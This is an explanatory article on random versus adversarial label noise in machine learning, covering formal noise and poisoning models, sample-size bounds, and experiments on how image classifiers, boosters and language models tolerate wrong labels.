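# Random versus adversarial label noise: how far labels and judgements that are partly wrong can be relied on

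## Kinds of label error and how they are modelled

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning system. The labels may be a radiologist's diagnoses, a crowd worker's ratings or the results of a program that checks answers. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) attributes such errors to human mistakes, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors, and in fields such as finance and security also to deliberate tampering. Theorists have studied the problem since the mid-1980s. The main distinction they draw is between random label noise, which occurs regardless of the item, and adversarial label noise, in which someone or something with an aim chooses where the errors go. Several other models lie between these two or go beyond them, and a guarantee that holds under one model can fail under another.

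### The learning problem

An example is an input with its label, such as an email marked "spam" or "legitimate". An unknown true rule gives every input its correct label. The learner is an algorithm that takes a sample of examples and returns a hypothesis, which is a rule for labelling inputs, including those outside the sample. The classical theory assumes that there are two possible labels and that inputs are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution in training and in use.

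The risk, or true error, of a hypothesis h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input, R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where c is the true rule. We can't measure risk directly from faulty labels, but we can count how often h differs from the recorded labels, which Diochnos calls the disagreement rate. The true rule disagrees with every wrong label, while a hypothesis that matches every label reproduces all the mistakes. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a hypothesis that disagrees with 2% of the labels might be perfect, or it might be wrong on 4% of inputs because it reproduces every labelling mistake and adds as many of its own.

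The usual goal is a hypothesis that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its risk is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this standard in 1984. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the learner needs ε because ruling out every rare case could require seeing all possible inputs, and δ because an unlucky draw can produce a very unrepresentative sample. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the standard with a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight, after a training period in which every traveller is fully searched. If a rule that is right for 80% of travellers is good enough, and the customs service wants to be 98% sure that the training period will produce such a rule, then ε = 0.2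 and δ = 0.02.

When the labels are correct, a simple method finds a rule with risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It starts with N candidate rules, one of them true, discards every rule that contradicts any example, and keeps any one of the rest. A rule with risk above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below Ne^(−εm), which is at most δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(N/δ). For the customs official, with 1,000 candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough.

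A single wrong label can make this method fail, because the true rule contradicts that label and so gets discarded with the bad rules. Angluin and Laird instead pick the rule that disagrees least often with the training labels, an approach known generally as empirical risk minimisation. Finding that rule can take a great deal of computation, but the principle is the natural baseline, and much of the theory of label noise is about when it still works. Although the learner trains on faulty labels, its risk is still measured against the true rule.

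Now take 10,000 labelled emails and a learner that must mark all the mail from a sender group as spam or all of it as legitimate. Suppose the true rule has this form too. Empirical risk minimisation then amounts to a majority vote within each group, since that disagrees with the fewest labels. One group, a hospital that sends appointment reminders, accounts for 5% of the mail: 500 emails, all legitimate. A hypothesis that gets only this group wrong has a risk of 5%. The learner will get the group wrong if more than 250 of its 500 labels are wrong, and the noise models differ in what determines how many are.

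### Errors with fixed odds

The mildest model is random noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced. Each label flips with probability η, the noise rate, independently of the input, the true class and whether other labels flip. In the customs hall, a search occasionally misses a smuggler's stash, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an ordinary traveller's luggage.

The rate η must be below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they fit the opposite rule better than the true one. Angluin and Laird say the model applies when a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, error-prone one classifies them. It does not apply to a noisy transmission line, which can corrupt the input as well as its label, so that the learner trains on a different distribution from the one it will be used on.

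In class-conditional noise, each true class has its own error rate. An annotator might label 20% of spam as legitimate but only 1% of legitimate mail as spam. The usual requirement is that the two rates sum to less than one, meaning that a "spam" label must be more likely on spam than on legitimate mail. This allows one of the rates to exceed one half. Diochnos considers this relevant to semi-supervised learning, where an earlier model supplies some of the labels and may be wrong more often than right on parts of the data.

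Under Massart noise, each input x has its own flip probability η(x), and the only condition is that no η(x) exceeds a fixed bound below one half. The model reflects the fact that experts find some cases harder than others. For example, the hospital's reminders, full of links and urgent dates, might be mislabelled 30% of the time and a colleague's lunch invitation almost never. Each flip is still random and independent of the others, and no one chooses its outcome. Tsybakov noise is a looser version that lets η(x) approach one half, provided that such inputs are rare enough.

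### Errors with an adversary

The remaining models contain an adversary, meaning whatever process would do the learner the most harm within stated limits. What varies is the limits.

Under random noise, each label is flipped with probability η. Under malicious classification noise, each example instead becomes open to corruption with probability η, and an adversary then decides whether to flip its label, perhaps in light of earlier examples and decisions. The adversary cannot change the input or ask for a different one. Diochnos remarks that the name is something of a paradox, because at equal η this model produces no more wrong labels than random noise, and usually fewer. The adversary can only decline to make flips that random noise would have made. Massart noise, in which the flip probability η(x) can vary with the input but never exceeds η, is a special case in which the adversary flips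 each open label with probability η(x)/η.

Under agnostic noise, as defined in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), an adversary replaces the true rule with another labelling function, possibly randomised, that differs from it with probability at most η over the inputs. The learner then receives ordinary independent examples with the substitute's labels. The adversary can concentrate all the errors on one kind of input, because no coin flip decides which examples it may mislabel. For example, if hospital reminders make up 5% of the mail and η is 5%, the substitute can label every reminder spam and everything else correctly.

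Some papers on this model measure a hypothesis's error against the original rule, which is what matters to someone who wants a working spam filter, and others measure it against the corrupted function. The best achievable error is about η on either measure, but Blanc points out that the methods for achieving it differ. Empirical risk minimisation is enough when error is measured against the corrupted function. When it is measured against the original rule, the learner needs a randomised hypothesis, which may answer by tossing a weighted coin, because no deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η.

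In the agnostic model, the adversary commits to its label errors before the sample is drawn. In a close variant, nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the whole sample first and then flips a share η of its labels. By the measure theorists use, this is not much worse. Blanc treats the two label-only models as equal up to polynomial factors in sample size and running time, drawing on the general result in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024).

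Valiant (1985) introduced malicious noise in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*. A coin is again flipped for each example, but on heads the adversary can now replace the entire example, both input and label. Kearns and Li specify in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution, the noise rate and the learner's current internal state. The main things it does not know are the learner's future coin flips and the examples still to be drawn.

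This model allows more harm than its coin flip suggests. Chance picks which rows of the dataset the adversary controls, but the adversary chooses what goes into them and may fill them all with invented hospital reminders marked "spam". For the email learner, this means the adversary decides which kinds of email the errors affect.

Nasty noise, introduced by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, lets the adversary change whole examples as well as their labels. The adversary sees the complete clean sample, knows the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm, and replaces examples of its choice with anything it likes. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, notes that a malicious adversary can only inject bad examples when permitted, whereas a nasty one can also choose good examples to erase. It could,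 for instance, remove correctly labelled hospital reminders from the data. How much harder this makes learning depends on the setting, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, prove that the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent in some settings and that the gap can be arbitrarily large in others.

The last kind is poisoning with a budget, where an attacker may corrupt up to a set share of the training data, wherever they choose, by altering examples or inserting new ones. This differs only slightly from nasty noise. Bshouty and colleagues let the number of replacements follow a binomial distribution, which for 10,000 emails and η = 3% means about 300, with a standard deviation of 17. A poisoning budget of 3% allows at most 300.

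Authors differ on how to separate noise from poisoning. Diochnos defines noise as corruption in which a random process determines which examples can be corrupted, so nasty noise counts as poisoning. Blanc and colleagues call it noise and describe noise and poisoning as closely related subjects.

| Model | What gets corrupted | Who picks the position | What the picker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Label | Chance, same odds for every example | Nothing |
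| Class-conditional noise | Label | Chance, with odds set by the true class | Nothing beyond the true class |
| Massart noise | Label | Chance, with odds set by the input and below one half | Nothing beyond the input |
| Malicious classification noise | Label | Chance; the adversary may decline to flip | The current example, earlier examples and its own earlier choices |
| Agnostic noise | Label | The adversary, before the sample exists | The true rule and the distribution, but not the sample |
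| Malicious noise | Whole example | Chance picks the row, the adversary its content | The true rule, the distribution and the learner's state, but not future draws |
| Nasty noise | Whole example | The adversary | The complete clean sample, the true rule, the distribution and the learning algorithm |
| Poisoning with a budget | Label or whole example, depending on the attack | The attacker | The training set, and possibly the learning algorithm |

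### Two questions that sort the models

Blanc and colleagues divide the field into "benign" models, in which the noise affects all examples alike, and "adversarial" ones, in which an adversary treats examples differently in order to thwart the learner. This division is a reasonable start, but Massart noise fits neither category, because it affects examples differently without being intended to thwart the learner. Two narrower questions are more useful to someone with a real dataset.

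One difference between the models is whether anything chooses which kinds of input get the wrong labels. Under random noise, the hospital's 500 emails receive roughly their proportionate share of the errors. Class-conditional and Massart noise can make errors more likely for some inputs than for others, but the difference in odds is fixed. Malicious classification noise can reduce the errors in one group and leave them in place in another, but it can never make more than about a fraction η of the labels wrong in any sizeable group. Because of this limit, it belongs with the random models, despite its name, in its effect on a learner who minimises disagreements. From agnostic noise onwards, nothing prevents the errors from concentrating in one group.

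Error models also differ in whether the errors can respond to the learner. Random, class-conditional and Massart errors do not depend on the learning algorithm. An agnostic adversary may choose its errors with a particular algorithm in mind but cannot react to the sample, although by the equivalence above this limits it little. A malicious adversary can adapt to the learner at each step, much as a spammer watches which of his messages the filter lets through and adjusts his "not spam" reports accordingly.

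All these models assume that the true rule and the distribution of clean inputs do not change during learning. But when a verifier (a program or model that marks outputs right or wrong) supplies the training reward, the model being trained produces the outputs that the verifier judges, so even a fixed flaw in the verifier can come up more and more often.

### Systematic errors without an aim

A systematic error depends on some property of the item and recurs whenever the property does. Such errors can occur without an adversary. Suppose a tired annotator habitually marks anything from the hospital as spam, because the reminders look like the phishing mails of an earlier batch. The annotator isn't trying to mislead the learner, but the errors are far from random, because the flip probability is 1 for the hospital's mail and 0 for all other mail.

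Which model applies depends on how often the annotator follows the habit. If the annotator follows it 30% of the time, independently for each email, this is Massart noise with a bound of 0.3, and 1.5% of all labels are wrong. If the annotator follows it every time, the Massart bound fails, and the weakest model in the table that still applies is agnostic noise with η = 5%. A saboteur targeting the hospital could then have produced the same dataset, so a learner that has only the data cannot tell the two apart, and a guarantee against the saboteur also covers the annotator's errors.

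Kearns and Li chose the worst case partly for this reason. They had in mind faulty teachers and unreliable communication equipment as much as enemies, and they argued that hardware failures do damage too unpredictable for any well-behaved model of error. A stronger version of their model, in which the adversary can change a fixed share of the sample, also covers "error bursts", in which a transmitter malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. The adversary in such a proof represents uncertainty about where the errors will fall. This assumption is pessimistic, because a habit of error with no aim behind it will seldom be the most damaging one possible.

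Applied papers describe labels as "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" or "noisy not at random", but the last term has more than one meaning. Diochnos reserves it for adversarial corruption and classes Massart noise as "noisy at random". An older convention applies it to any error whose probability depends on the features of the input, including the tired annotator's errors, however weak or strong the habit. A paper that reports robustness to noise "not at random" may therefore have tested only errors on hard cases near a decision boundary.

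## What independent random errors cost a learner

Under random noise at rate η, a learner can still find the true rule by picking the candidate that disagrees least often with the labels, but it needs more data than it would without the noise.

### Why the best rule still disagrees least

Take a rule with true error R and compare its answer on a fresh example with the noisy label. There are two ways for them to disagree. The label may be correct and the rule wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)R, because the flips do not depend on the input. Or the label may be wrong and the rule right, with probability η(1 − R). If both are wrong they agree, since only two labels exist. Adding the two cases gives

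disagreement = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The true rule has true error R = 0 and is expected to disagree with a share η of the labels. Each percentage point of true error adds 1 − 2η points of expected disagreement. When η is below one half, this amount is positive, so ranking the candidates by expected disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by true error. When η is one half, every rule has the same expected disagreement, so the labels cannot be used to tell good rules from bad ones.

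Angluin and Laird built their analysis on this fact. As Diochnos points out, it holds even if the true rule is not among the candidates: the least bad candidate still has the lowest expected disagreement. The learner needs to know neither η nor which labels are wrong. (The same equation describes test scores computed from a randomly flawed answer key.)

In the email example, with 10,000 emails and 10% noise, a perfect filter will disagree with about 1,000 labels. A filter that gets only the hospital's mail wrong will disagree with about 1,400. Among the hospital's 500 emails, about 50 labels will be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6.7. The majority vote fails only if more than 250 are wrong, which is about 30 standard deviations away. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent draws strays far from its expected value, puts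 the chance of such a failure below 10⁻⁶⁹.

The vote is still reliable at much higher noise rates. At 40% noise, the group has about 200 wrong labels, and the chance of a wrong majority is around two in a million. At 45% noise, that chance is about 1%.

### How many more labels

The equation gives the expected rates of disagreement, and the rates observed in a real sample will differ somewhat from them. Angluin and Laird worked out how large the sample must be for these differences not to matter.

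Call a rule bad if its true error is ε or more. Its expected disagreement is then at least ε(1 − 2η) above that of the true rule. If every candidate's observed rate lies within half that gap of its expected rate, no bad rule can come out ahead of the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given candidate strays further than this in m examples is at most 2exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). With |H| candidates, the chance that any of them does so is at most |H| times as large. Requiring that to be no more than δ gives the sample size:

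m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The noise enters only through the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is squared because noise narrows the gap between the rules' observed error rates in proportion to 1 − 2η. Sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) expresses the same factor as an effective sample size, with D noisy labels carrying about as much information as D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. The table applies both forms. Its last column uses the customs official from the previous section, who has 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

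| Noise rate | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth | Travellers that suffice for the customs official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10,000 | 576 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6,400 | 900 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 1,600 | 3,598 |
| 40% | 25 | 400 | 14,392 |
| 45% | 100 | 100 | 57,565 |

A label with a 30% chance of error is therefore better value than a clean one only if it costs less than 16% as much. Improving annotators saves the largest share of data when they are very poor. Cutting the noise from 45% to 40% reduces the data needed by three quarters, while cutting it from 10% to zero saves only about a third.

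The bound gives a sample size that is sufficient but often far larger than necessary. With clean labels the formula gives 576 travellers, although the official would need only 55 if he or she discarded every rule that contradicts an example. Most of the difference comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. Diochnos notes that Laird found a better bound that grows only with 1/ε. For infinite families of rules, such as all straight lines that divide a plane, the VC dimension, a measure of the family's richness, replaces the logarithm of |H|, and the noise factor stays the same.

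The learner needs an upper limit on η to use the formula, and can find one from the data if the true rule is among the candidates. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a limit of 1/4, draws a sample and checks whether the best candidate's disagreement rate is clearly below that limit. If not, it tries 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample each time. Diochnos proves that, with high probability, the accepted limit is at least a quarter as far from one half as the true rate. Using this limit in place of the true rate therefore increases the required sample size at most sixteenfold.

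### More than two classes

With more than two classes, most of the labels can be wrong and the learner can still succeed. In the usual model, symmetric noise, each label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. The correct label appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong one with probability η/(K − 1). The correct label is therefore the most common as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

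*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this to inputs whose true class is uncertain. If a class has probability p for some input, its probability among the noisy labels is η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p. When η is below the threshold, this probability rises with p, so the most probable class stays the same.

A classifier trained on the noisy labels will therefore approach the lowest achievable error if its probability estimates converge on the right values as the data grow. Earlier work had proved such convergence for several types of neural network under suitable training conditions. The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't give the sample size needed. In experiments with two ten-class image datasets, however, Priebe and colleagues found that accuracy fell very slowly until the noise approached 90%.

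The threshold is this high only because the wrong labels are spread evenly. When the researchers instead gave all the mislabelled examples in each class the same wrong label, the threshold fell to 50%. With ten classes and plenty of data, a learner can therefore tolerate a 60% error rate if the errors are spread over the nine wrong classes, but not if each class's errors all go to one.

Uneven error rates can also cause some harm with two classes. When the annotator mislabels 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a learner that ignores this difference can end up with an error 1.63 times the lowest achievable, according to an older result that Priebe and colleagues cite. This affects only ambiguous emails, because if a perfect rule exists, the lowest achievable error is zero, and multiplying it by 1.63 still gives zero.

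### An early test on image classifiers

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on random label noise in 2017, when many researchers feared that neural networks would simply memorise wrong labels. For *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they added randomly labelled examples to a fixed set of correctly labelled images, then measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

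On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each clean one. At 100 to one, about 11 labels in 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 by chance, so the noise rate is 89%, just below the 90% threshold. A small convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, still reached 91% accuracy, while a single-layer network reached only about 40%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a much deeper network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five per clean one, the right class was among a network's top five predictions for 70% of images.

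In these experiments the number of clean labels stayed the same as the noise grew. In a dataset of fixed size, each additional wrong label replaces a correct one, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. The number of clean labels needed also rose with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

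Those figures agree well with the theory. With α random labels per clean one, the correct label's lead over any wrong one is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels needed should grow roughly as (1 + α)². Raising α from 10 to 50 should multiply the total by about 21. In the experiment, it rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23.

One explanation is that wrong labels largely cancel out during training. A network learns in small steps, each based on the average correction over a batch of examples. Corrections from random labels point in different directions, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. As this explanation predicts, larger batches made training more robust. The best step size fell as noise increased.

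Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong classes, including the ones a network most easily confuses with the right one. On MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. In another test, the noisy examples came from outside the dataset. Photographs of other kinds of object did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and images of pure static did no noticeable damage.

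These results depend on the stated assumption that an unknown random process, rather than an adversary, produces the errors. In the experiments, a wrong label could depend on the true class but never on the individual image. None of them covers an annotator who always mislabels one recognisable kind of picture.

### Random text in language-model pretraining

A language model learns from raw text by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. The token that actually follows is the label, and the classes are the 50,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary, so the (K − 1)/K threshold is close to 100%. Unlike label noise, though, garbled web text damages the context as well as the label.

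Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on web text mixed with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Prediction loss on clean text, the usual measure of a model's error, rose by only 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks hardly changed. Noise concentrated on a narrow band of the vocabulary raised the loss even less, but its effect on accuracy was less clear. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with one type of classifier on top of the model and not at all with another.

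Their explanation is that a context made of random tokens never occurs in clean text, so what the model learns about it need not interfere with its other predictions. The static images in the 2017 experiments were probably harmless for the same reason.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* offers a way to estimate how much damaged text raises a model's loss. Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on translation and on ordinary language modelling, with 63 runs for each task. They used three amounts of data and damaged between 0% and 50% of the samples, replacing half the tokens in each damaged sample. They then fitted a formula in which the reducible part of the loss is proportional to 1/(D^β Q^γ), where D is the amount of data and Q is the share of undamaged samples.

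The fitted γ was about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for language modelling. The paper compares these values with simple theories of effective sample size, which typically give an exponent of at least 1, and concludes that the models are more robust to moderate damage than predicted. That comparison overstates the difference, because the formula also raises D to the power β. The exponent for effective data is therefore γ/β, or about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for language modelling. With 30% of the samples damaged, a language model thus does about as well as if it had 30% less data. The two-class theory predicts a far greater loss, with 30% noise destroying 84% of the data's value, but it is a poor guide here because the random tokens scatter over a huge vocabulary and half of each damaged sample is intact.

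In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that random text can not only waste data but also make training diverge, meaning that the loss shoots up and stays up. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds per setting, and none of the runs on clean data diverged. The most harmful noise consisted of five different tokens inserted at random places between the real ones, similar to a string of hash codes, which uses few characters. With this noise, a model of 540 million parameters never diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise and always did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily, and one with 35 layers did so in 15% of runs at 5% noise.

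This qualifies the reassuring result for GPT-2, which came from a small model and mostly from noise spread over the whole vocabulary. It is consistent with the averaging argument, which assumes that the learner finds the rule with the least disagreement, because here the search for that rule failed. QK-layernorm, a known stabiliser that rescales the quantities a model's attention layers compare, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, though clean data still gave the lowest loss.

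Noise can also waste some of a model's training. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, replaced whole passages with random tokens and found that models learn to use some of the noise to predict the rest. A short warm-up on artificial sequences with simple structure reduced this. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model that had the warm-up needed 49% less natural text to reach the final loss of one without it. The warm-up helped at every noise level tested, and helped more as the noise increased, so the 49% does not measure the effect of the noise alone.

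### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task, uses much smaller datasets, often with explicit labels. This is closer to the setting of the theory. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three older models and noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, with these accuracies, in per cent, on clean test data:

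| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered scores by between 0.6 and 3.7 points. Flipping 40% lowered them severely, and Qwen2 did little better than random guessing. With enough data, a learner that minimises disagreements with the labels should still learn despite 40% noise, but it needs 25 times as many labels as it would without noise. A large model can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the pattern in the correct majority. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points in these results may be due to chance.

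Noise in the inputs was almost harmless. When 40% of the training reviews contained typing errors, all three models stayed within half a point of the accuracy they reached without the errors.

To add noise to the translation data, the researchers replaced reference translations with unrelated sentences. At 40% noise, Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by only 1.6 points out of 52, and Qwen2's by 2.1 out of 45. Small losses like these are expected under the many-class argument when errors scatter over very many wrong answers. The question-answering results fit that argument less well. Random wrong answers scatter there too, but Llama-2's score fell from 86 to 52 at 30% noise and was 74 at 40%.

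Errors in worked solutions used as training data are seldom random flips. A model-written solution may reach a wrong answer through mostly sound steps, or a right answer through bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) therefore varies the correctness of the reasoning and of the final answer separately across 361 fine-tuning configurations.

Such errors can be surprisingly harmless. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on solutions written by people, because the stronger model's text is closer to what the trained model would produce. In the experiments behind *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a model for mathematics and programming, removing incorrect solutions made no significant difference overall, though it helped on easy problems and hurt slightly on hard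 ones.

Errors of content can also do far more harm than you would expect from their number. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on data that was only 10% incorrect sharply reduced its accuracy and safety. Under the theory of independent flips, 10% noise would only have multiplied the data needed by 1.6.

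## When random errors do not average out

The argument that random errors average out assumes that the learner counts how often each candidate rule disagrees with the labels, that it searches all the rules, and that noise affects every input equally. In practice, learners often minimise some other quantity, lack the computing time for a full search, or react to single examples, and noise rarely affects all inputs equally. Any of these differences can allow random errors to do lasting harm.

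### Losses that weigh mistakes instead of counting them

A count of mistakes changes in jumps, so a learner cannot tell from it which small adjustment would improve a classifier. Most learners therefore minimise a smoother substitute called a loss. The classifier gives each example a score. The sign of the score is the answer, and its size is the confidence. The margin is the score's size if the answer matches the label, and minus that size if it does not. The loss falls as the margin rises. Most popular losses are also convex, which here means that the penalty for disagreeing with a label grows at least in proportion to the confidence.

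Boosting algorithms combine many weak classifiers into one weighted vote, and most do so by minimizing a convex loss. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010; first published in 2008) proves that random label noise can make them fail. For every convex loss that meets some mild conditions, and every noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that the booster classifies perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones.

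The dataset has four examples, two of them identical. Each has two features and a positive true label. The learner chooses a weight for each feature, and the score is the weighted sum. A rule that uses only the first feature classifies every example correctly, because that feature is always positive. The table applies this construction to 10% noise and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), with the smaller features set to about a hundredth of the largest.

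| Example | Copies | Features | Score with weights (2.32, 0) | Score with weights (2.32, 18.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| "Puller" | 1 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| "Penaliser" | 2 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Average loss with 10% noise | | | 0.594 | 0.568 |

The weights in the last column minimise the loss but misclassify both penalisers. With clean labels, the learner could keep raising the first weight until every score was well above zero. With noise, a tenth of the labels on the large-margin example are negative. A first weight of 100 would raise the three weak scores to 1, but the loss on each of those negative labels would be about 100, and the average loss would be 2.8. These negative labels therefore keep the first weight near 2.3, which leaves the other scores close to zero.

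The learner can then reduce the loss only by changing the second weight. Raising this weight by 1 adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penaliser's. The net effect is a lower loss, so the learner keeps raising the weight until it misclassifies both penalisers. A learner that minimised the number of disagreements with the noisy labels would not do this, because the correct rule disagrees with 10% of them and the rule that misclassifies the penalisers disagrees with 50%.

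Neither stopping training early nor setting a cap on the total weight in advance prevents the failure. Long and Servedio also tested a version with 21 yes-or-no features, in which a simple majority vote of the features always gives the true class. With 10% noise, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, the best-known booster. LogitBoost and MadaBoost use losses that grow more slowly than AdaBoost's, but their average errors were still 30% and 27%. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that LogitBoost, when trained on this problem, gave relatively large weights to mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penaliser.

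These datasets are designed to be difficult, and the theorem does not show how common such cases are in practice. Related problems also occur outside boosting. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that the hinge loss, used by support vector machines, is not robust to uniform noise. It also cites a study in which the performance of linear support vector machines degraded significantly when 5% of labels were flipped.

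One response is to use a non-convex loss, which the theorem does not cover. Such a loss can level off, so that it penalises a very confident disagreement with the label little more than a mild one. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in favour of BrownBoost, a boosting algorithm of this kind. However, non-convex losses are harder to optimise and may have several local minima.

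Another response is to use a symmetric loss, one for which the penalties at margins z and −z add up to the same constant for every z. Random noise then leaves the ranking of rules unchanged, as it does for a count of mistakes. The simplest example is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed a dataset on which the rule that minimises this loss gets half the examples wrong even with clean labels. The loss falls as much when a rule becomes more confident about an easy example as when it corrects a mistake. Its robustness means that noise does not make the result worse, not that the result is accurate. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

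In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) instead blame the restriction to weighted sums. In a weighted sum, each weight affects every example, so the large-margin example limits the scores of the others. A decision tree can give each region of inputs its own score. They prove that random noise below 50% does not change the answer at any leaf of a given tree if the convex loss is symmetric in their sense (it treats the two classes alike) and the learner trains on the whole domain. Their experiments on the four-example dataset agree, but this dataset is an easy test for a tree because every true label is positive, so a tree with no branches gets them all right.

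This explanation fits the original proof, which relies on a linear rule having to make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses. It also suggests that neural networks can tolerate so much random noise, even though they usually train on a convex loss too, because a flexible network is more like the tree than the weighted sum.

### Searches that take too long

A learner that counts disagreements with the labels still has to find the rule with the fewest. This search can be infeasible even for quite simple rules. Diochnos gives the example of conjunctions, which are true only if several conditions all hold. A different method sometimes avoids the search, as it does for conjunctions, but nobody has found an efficient method for parity rules.

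A parity rule labels an n-bit input 1 if a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of 1s. With correct labels, each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns record which bits belong to the subset. As Servedio explains, Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, quickly finds a rule that fits all the examples.

With random noise, every addition weakens the signal. The sum of t equations is correct with probability

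1/2 + (1 − 2η)^t / 2.

At 10% noise, a single equation is correct 90% of the time, a sum of ten equations is correct 55% of the time, and a sum of fifty is correct 50.0007% of the time. Solving for 100 random bits by elimination typically requires adding about fifty equations for each bit. A majority vote would need roughly five billion independent sums of fifty equations to detect such a small advantage.

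If the inputs are uniformly random, a small sample is enough to identify the true parity rule. Any wrong rule is wrong on exactly half of the inputs, so ε can be set to 0.5 in the sample-size formula from the previous section. For 100 bits, 10% noise and 99% confidence, the formula gives 933 examples. But checking every candidate rule against them would mean testing 2^100 rules, or about 10^30.

The best known algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, keeps the sums short. It groups examples that agree on a block of bits, then adds examples from the same group together, which cancels the whole block at once. After it has done this for every block, each sum contains only about √n examples, or ten for 100 bits. However, it needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples to find enough matches, which is only slightly fewer than exponentially many. A variant by Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than n examples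 but takes even longer to run. As of September 2026, nobody had improved on these two algorithms in more than 20 years, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026).

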